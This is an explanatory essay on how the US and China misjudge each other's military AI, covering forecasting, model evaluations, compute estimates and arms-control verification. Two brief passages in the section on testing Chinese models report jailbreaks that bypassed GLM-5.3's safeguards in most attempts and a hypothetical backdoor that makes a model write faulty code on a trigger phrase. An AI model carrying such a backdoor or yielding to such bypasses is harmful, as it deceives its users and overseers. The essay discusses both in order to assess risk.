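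Predicting an attack is especially difficult because attacks are rare. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance in any month that a rival is preparing one, and a tool detects 95% of real preparations and gives a false alarm in 2% of the other months. The chance that an alarm is real is then 0.001 × 0.95 divided by (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.02), or about 4.5%. A commander who has heard that the tool is "95% accurate" could easily take an alarm to mean that the rival is almost certainly preparing an attack.

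People misread signals too, and a tool that misread them less often would make war less likely. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that advanced AI might be less affected by the emotions and mental limits that distort human judgement. The effect would depend on whether officers could see what the tool had relied on and had time to question it.

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union tried something similar with much simpler computers. Its intelligence service, the KGB, fed tens of thousands of military, economic and political facts into a model that compared Soviet strength with American strength. According to a 1990 review for the American president's intelligence advisory board, the model set American strength at 100, and a Soviet score of 60 was considered safe and 40 dangerously low. By 1984 the Soviet score was 45, although the Soviet Union had more nuclear warheads than the United States.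 The KGB was also searching at the time for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack, which it wasn't.

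## Better analysis and selective disclosure

The KGB's model reduced thousands of facts to a single score, which no later event could prove right or wrong. Analysts can avoid this mistake by writing down exactly what they believe and when they expect to find out whether it is true. But careful analysis can't recover facts that a rival has hidden well, so governments have also tried to get each other to disclose some of them.

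### The 80-aircraft notice, step by step

Outsiders know very little about the PLA's request for a system to control more than 80 airborne assets, so it is a good example of when to use a careful procedure.

An analyst should start with a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "By December 2026 the PLA had issued at least one ordinary unit a working system with which one command post could direct more than 80 aircraft at once from more than 200 miles away." "China is making rapid progress in drone swarms" is too vague to test. The first claim is about fielding, whereas the notice by itself marks a stage between an idea and a purchase.

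The PLA published the notice in 2023 or 2024, so the evidence is two to four years old, and the PLA may have finished or abandoned the project since then. The only source is CSET's reading of a document that is no longer online. The televised test with 200 drones and CETC's claim of 96 are separate evidence that Chinese engineers can coordinate large swarms, but controlling a swarm from nearby is much easier than controlling one from 200 miles away.

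Several explanations fit the notice, and each predicts different traces:

| Explanation | What outsiders might see |
|---|---|
| A supplier built the system and units use it | A contract award, then notices for repairs or training, and articles by officers who have used it |
| A laboratory built a prototype and the project ended | A contract award and some papers or patents, but nothing from ordinary units |
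| Nobody suitable bid | A cancelled tender or a second notice |
| The PLA already had such a system and wanted another supplier | Signs of large swarms in exercises before the notice |
| "Control" meant only tracking or assigning routes | Later documents about air traffic software |

The analyst can then estimate in stages the probability that an ordinary PLA unit has such a system. A reasonable guess is a 50% chance that the PLA signed a contract, a 40% chance that the contract led to a working system, and a 50% chance that the PLA then issued the system to an ordinary unit. Multiplying these gives 10%. The possibility that another project produced something equivalent might raise the total to 15%. The chance that a working prototype exists somewhere in China is much higher, perhaps 50%.

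These numbers are rough. Raising each of the first three by 15 points would increase their product from 10% to about 23%, and lowering each by the same amount would cut it to 3%. But anyone who disagrees with the 15% figure can see which step to dispute, which isn't possible with a sentence such as "the PLA may be close to fielding large swarms".

The estimate also needs a review date, such as 1 December 2027, or earlier if a contract award or a photograph appears. Even then, nobody outside China may know whether the claim was true, so the analyst should add a forecast that can be checked against public sources, such as whether reliable evidence of a unit with the system will appear by that date. If a fielded system had a 30% chance of becoming public, the chance of seeing such evidence would be 0.15 × 0.3, or about 4.5%, plus a little for systems that the PLA fields before then.

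### Do structured methods and numbers help?

Intelligence agencies have known for decades that expressing probabilities in words causes confusion. In a 1951 estimate, American analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led their office, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

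American agencies now have a standard scale in which "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%. The scale would put the 15% estimate for the swarm system in the same category as an estimate of 5%, although the odds are more than three times as high. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such differences matter, using 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Rounding the forecasts to categories like these made them less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy.

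Analysts can also be well calibrated, which means that events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found their calibration very good. When the analysts erred, their probabilities were usually too cautious.

The evidence for structured techniques is weaker. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed. The analyst lists the possible explanations in a table, marks which evidence is inconsistent with each, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, gave 50 intelligence analysts a problem about which of four tribes a person belonged to. The half who had just learned the technique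 and used it were slightly less accurate than the other half. Two simple statistical corrections, adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging across analysts, cut the average error by 61%.

The tribal problem was artificial and came with all the relevant information, so the technique may still help on problems where an analyst could overlook an explanation. The table of explanations for the swarm notice is useful for that reason, but there is little evidence that filling in such a table makes the final probability more accurate.

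Training in probability has better support. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of it made forecasters 6% to 11% more accurate than untrained ones over a year. But questions in forecasting tournaments usually have public answers within months. An analyst who estimates how well a PLA swarm resists jamming may never learn the answer, and so can't improve from feedback in the same way.

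### Testing Chinese models

Open-weight models are one part of a rival's AI that foreigners can test for themselves. The American government does this through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In April 2026 CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that the model did worse in CAISI's private tests than in DeepSeek's own technical report. Developers can't prepare a model for questions they have never seen, so private tests are a useful check on their claims.

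The next Chinese model, GLM-5.2, did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, which Zhipu released in June, was about as capable overall as an OpenAI model from the previous December.

In July, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. In ExploitBench, a model gets 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and tries to turn each into a working attack. The other test, The Last Ones, is the 32-step attack on a small simulated company network.

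| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | Much higher |
| ExploitBench, flaws that let the model run any code it liked | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average step reached | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones, complete takeovers | Not given | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

One takeover in ten attempts is only a rough measure, because a model with a true success rate of 30% would manage one or none about 15% of the time. But the difference between 0 and 20 out of 41 is much too large to be luck. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure what the models could do at their best.

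Within weeks the table no longer included the best Chinese model. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published its weights two weeks later, and in September CAISI found it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. By Zhipu's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, while Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws, GLM-5.3 was slightly ahead, with 84.5% to 83.8%. An analyst could therefore call the Chinese model either level with the American one or far behind it, depending on the test. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* combined several tests and put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models.

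Tests can also show how easy a model is to misuse. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells competing models, but anyone can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the experiment.

These tests do not cover models that Chinese companies or the PLA keep private. They also do not show which models PLA units use, since a unit may never have installed the model tested. Testers cannot be sure they have seen all of a model's behavior, either. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that ordinary evaluations may not detect differences in how Chinese models behave. For example, a developer could train a model to write faulty code only when it sees a certain phrase.

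Politicians can also draw broad claims from narrow results. After CAISI's first tests of DeepSeek's models in 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in NIST's announcement that "American AI dominates". CAISI had tested one company's models, and its results did not cover Chinese forces.

The NIST centre has since been renamed the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and it uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the government used to write "AI". A Chinese analyst who knows the older meaning of "super intelligence" could easily think an American document about commercial "SI systems" was about machines that surpass humans at nearly everything, much as an American might misread *zhineng*.

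### Counting chips and data centres

Analysts who can't test a model may try to estimate how much computation a rival could have used to train it. Suppose satellite images and power records suggest that a data centre holds 100,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If the owner uses them at 40% of capacity for 90 days, the total is 100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds, or about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. At 20% of capacity, the total would be half that.

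A count of a country's chips is useful as an upper limit on how much computing it could have done. A country with 100,000 chips can't have done the work of a million in the same time, whatever its leaders say. But the count leaves out chips that its companies rent abroad or have hidden, and it doesn't measure how well engineers used the rest.

Training methods also improve. If the computation needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in two years will produce as good a model as a run of 9 × 10<sup>26</sup> today. And a developer can improve a finished model's answers by letting it reason for longer, without a new training run that outsiders could notice.

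The count is even less useful for small military models, such as those that run on drones.

### Transparency and security

A rival could answer many of these questions by letting inspectors in. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why states seldom do. A worthwhile agreement must let the monitoring state see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that it can defeat the other state. If any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would also reveal too much, no agreement is possible, even though both states would save money by arming less.

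Their model has a monitoring state A and a state B that might arm in secret. When B lets no inspectors in, B will keep its promise not to arm if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k.

Here λ is the chance that B's secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that A's spies or satellites detect it. S is the value the agreement saves both states by avoiding an arms race or war, G is what B gains from new weapons, and k is the cost of the programme. The full version also gives future payoffs less weight than present ones.

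With invented values of 10% for λ, 10 for S, 40 for G and 1 for k, the right side is 3 and the left side is 1 + 9τ, so the agreement works if A has at least a 22% chance of detecting cheating in each period. A may easily reach 22% for missile silos. For software, the chance might be only 5%, in which case B would have to admit inspectors.

Suppose inspections raise τ to 50%. A must then give B about 5.5 of the 10 units to make honesty worthwhile, and can keep 4.5. But if the inspectors also learn how to disable B's command network, that raises what A can gain by attacking. If the gain exceeds 4.5, as it may, A will break the deal. B expects this, so it doesn't let the inspectors in.

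Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off in three periods that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections in the 1990s because it believed the United States would use what it learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that could have exposed its military weaknesses, while France wouldn't accept limits on German arms without inspections. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor on its own.

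The historical evidence is fairly strong because the three cases are so different, though other causes also contributed. Earlier scholars emphasized domestic politics more, and Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks at home are hard to satisfy only because adequate inspections are so risky.

The model is less helpful with overestimation, because A can miss arming but never sees arming that isn't there. In the real Iraqi case, American intelligence saw weapons programs that didn't exist. A state that risks blame for weapons it doesn't have gains less from keeping its promise not to arm, so false alarms would probably make agreements even harder to reach.

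### Notifications, hotlines and promises

Confidence-building measures ask for less than inspections. They are arrangements that make a rival's behaviour easier to interpret without limiting its weapons.

| Measure | Error it could correct | What it would leave unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of large tests and exercises | Mistaking a swarm exercise for the start of an attack | How well the swarm works |
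| Shared test standards | Comparing figures that measure different things | Which systems are in service |
| A hotline for incidents | Taking a malfunction for an order from the other government | Whether the caller is telling the truth |
| A statement on human control of nuclear weapons | Believing that the rival has handed the launch decision to a machine | How far AI shapes the warnings and options that leaders see |

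None of these would have shown American analysts whether the PLA bought the 80-aircraft system. They mainly help in a crisis, when a mistake about what a rival is doing can be more urgent to correct than one about what it owns.

Notifications and hotlines also fail in ordinary ways. In January 1995, Russian radar operators took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the message never reached the radar crews. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. A hotline for AI incidents would not help either if nobody answered it.

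Shared test standards look easier, because engineers on both sides could agree on how to measure whether a drone keeps working under jamming without revealing their own results. A Chinese official might still distrust an American proposal, because CAISI's mandate includes ensuring that the United States dominates international AI standards.

The most concrete promise so far came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This addresses the fear of an automatic launch, but an American president could honour it in full and still decide within minutes whether to launch, based on a faulty AI warning.

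### After the Shenzhen summit

Talks have since broadened. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety while military talks continued, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Stan (2026) describes in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* how Xi then promoted AI cooperation before the two met again in Shenzhen in November.

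The main result for military AI came out a day after that meeting. On 20 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes well beyond the 2024 statement because it also covers conventional weapons. But a television interview with one side's treasury secretary is weaker evidence than a text that both governments have signed.

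"Involved" is also a vague word. An officer who approves 100 targets an hour is involved in every decision, but has 36 seconds for each. An officer who sets a swarm's search area in the morning and lets it choose targets all day could also be called involved. Outsiders couldn't easily tell from a drone's behaviour which method an army was using, or whether anyone had approved the target.

The United States and China also still disagree about AI chips and export controls, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). They have a principle and a plan for a channel, but neither gives either side a way to check the other's military AI.

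### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that new technology could make rivals less willing to be monitored, even though better sensors and analysis should let a state verify more while intruding less.

Daley starts with the 1963 negotiations for a nuclear test ban. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a ban on underground tests needed inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. The treaty that followed didn't cover underground tests.

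His example for AI is an imaginary agreement in which the United States and China must declare any training run above a certain size. Each would hand over records of how its data centres used their chips. The problem develops as follows:

1. The monitoring state's AI gets better at analysing the records, and so at catching undeclared runs.
2. The same analysis reveals more about other things, such as how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly the country could mobilise its chips.
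3. The monitored state, which must also worry about what future software will find in stored data, hands over less.
4. With less data, the monitoring state is less sure that nobody is cheating.
5. Opponents of the agreement at home say that this doubt is unacceptable and demand more access, which makes the monitored state more worried still.

Daley illustrates the last step with nuclear tests. A state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, though this was hard to do. Opponents of a test ban emphasised the possibility while supporters emphasised the difficulty, and no instrument could measure how much risk was acceptable.

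His remedy is "filterability", which means designing monitoring to reveal whether a state has complied and as little else as possible. The monitored state must be able to check what the other side collected and kept. A data centre might report only that no run had passed the limit, with a cryptographic proof, rather than hand over its logs. Even these reports would leak some information, since a year of daily yes-or-no answers would show when the laboratory trains its largest models. Quarterly answers would reveal much less but might come too late.

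Arms controllers have done something similar with physical objects. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived outside the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. They checked what came out and could X-ray large containers, but did not tour the workshops. Software is harder to monitor this way because a copy can leave the building without passing through a gate.

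Daley also wants governments and companies to test such systems together before they negotiate. Scientists spent two decades testing ideas later used in the system for verifying the comprehensive test ban, but he thinks AI would need much shorter cycles. He concedes that nobody knows whether filterability would work against a determined state and that recent experiments on limiting disclosure cover only six narrow tasks.

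The argument is plausible, but it applies mainly to monitoring that needs the other side's cooperation. When satellites improved in the 1960s, the superpowers could use them without each other's permission, and agreements became easier. In Coe and Vaynman's model, that amounts to raising τ without admitting inspectors. The argument applies more to better analysis of data that a rival could refuse to provide, and AI monitoring would probably need a lot of such data.

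Daley also assumes that both countries want warning of each other's progress, but a country that expects a decisive lead would have little reason to give it up. His agreement would cover training runs, so it could reduce surprises about the largest models without correcting errors about drones already in service.

### No agreed yardstick

Daley admits that the size of a training run is only a temporary proxy for what a model can do. A better metric would have to measure the model's abilities directly, which is hard to do with a single number.

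One possible yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

To calculate perplexity, testers show the model a text and record the probability it gave each word before seeing that word. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities. If a model gave four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, the product is 1/1,024, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 1,024, or about 5.7. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 5.7 equally likely words. A better predictor has a lower perplexity.

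Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, gives a single number, needs no human judges and has no obvious ceiling at human ability. But it misses much of what makes a model useful or dangerous. For example, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and getting rewards, can make a model much better at breaking into networks without making it better at predicting text. A limit based on perplexity could therefore lead laboratories to use more reinforcement learning.

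Two laboratories in the same country could disagree about what to measure even if both wanted limits. The American and Chinese armed forces would also have to agree on how to measure a swarm's resistance to jamming, and each would have strong reasons to keep the results secret.

The incentive to cheat also depends on how a measure of a model's capability is used. A laboratory subject to a capability limit would want its model to look weaker than it is, while an army hoping to deter an attack would want its model to look stronger. A measure used for both purposes would have to resist manipulation in both directions.

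### Reasons to keep a rival guessing

Some strategists would object that governments shouldn't try to correct every mistake, because a rival's uncertainty can be useful. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but its neighbours have to allow for them. Similarly, Chinese planners may be less willing to send an invasion fleet if they can't rule out that American AI would find it. In the bargaining example with a prize worth 100, a state that overestimated its rival was willing to concede more.

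Disclosure can also expose weakness. If the PLA revealed that its swarms failed under moderate jamming, the US would correct its overestimate but also learn what equipment its navy should buy. Accurate information can even make a close technology race more dangerous. Supporters of disclosure can reply that the uncertainty that deters a Chinese invasion may also lead China to build more missiles or launch them on a doubtful warning. Which effect is larger probably depends on what China is unsure about. Doubt that an invasion would succeed encourages caution, but China has reason to build or launch missiles quickly if it doubts that its nuclear forces would survive an attack.

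This suggests that states should be selective about what they disclose. They could explain how they test AI before using it, who must approve its recommendations and what happened in past accidents, without revealing the conditions in which the AI fails. Most of these disclosures would require little sacrifice, so a rival may not believe them, as Fearon's argument implies.

Iraq had both problems. After his capture, Saddam Hussein told an American interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would react to his refusal to readmit inspectors. In December 2002, with an American invasion approaching, Iraq gave the United Nations a declaration of about 12,000 pages saying it had no banned weapons. That claim was true, but after years of Iraqi obstruction the American government did not believe it.
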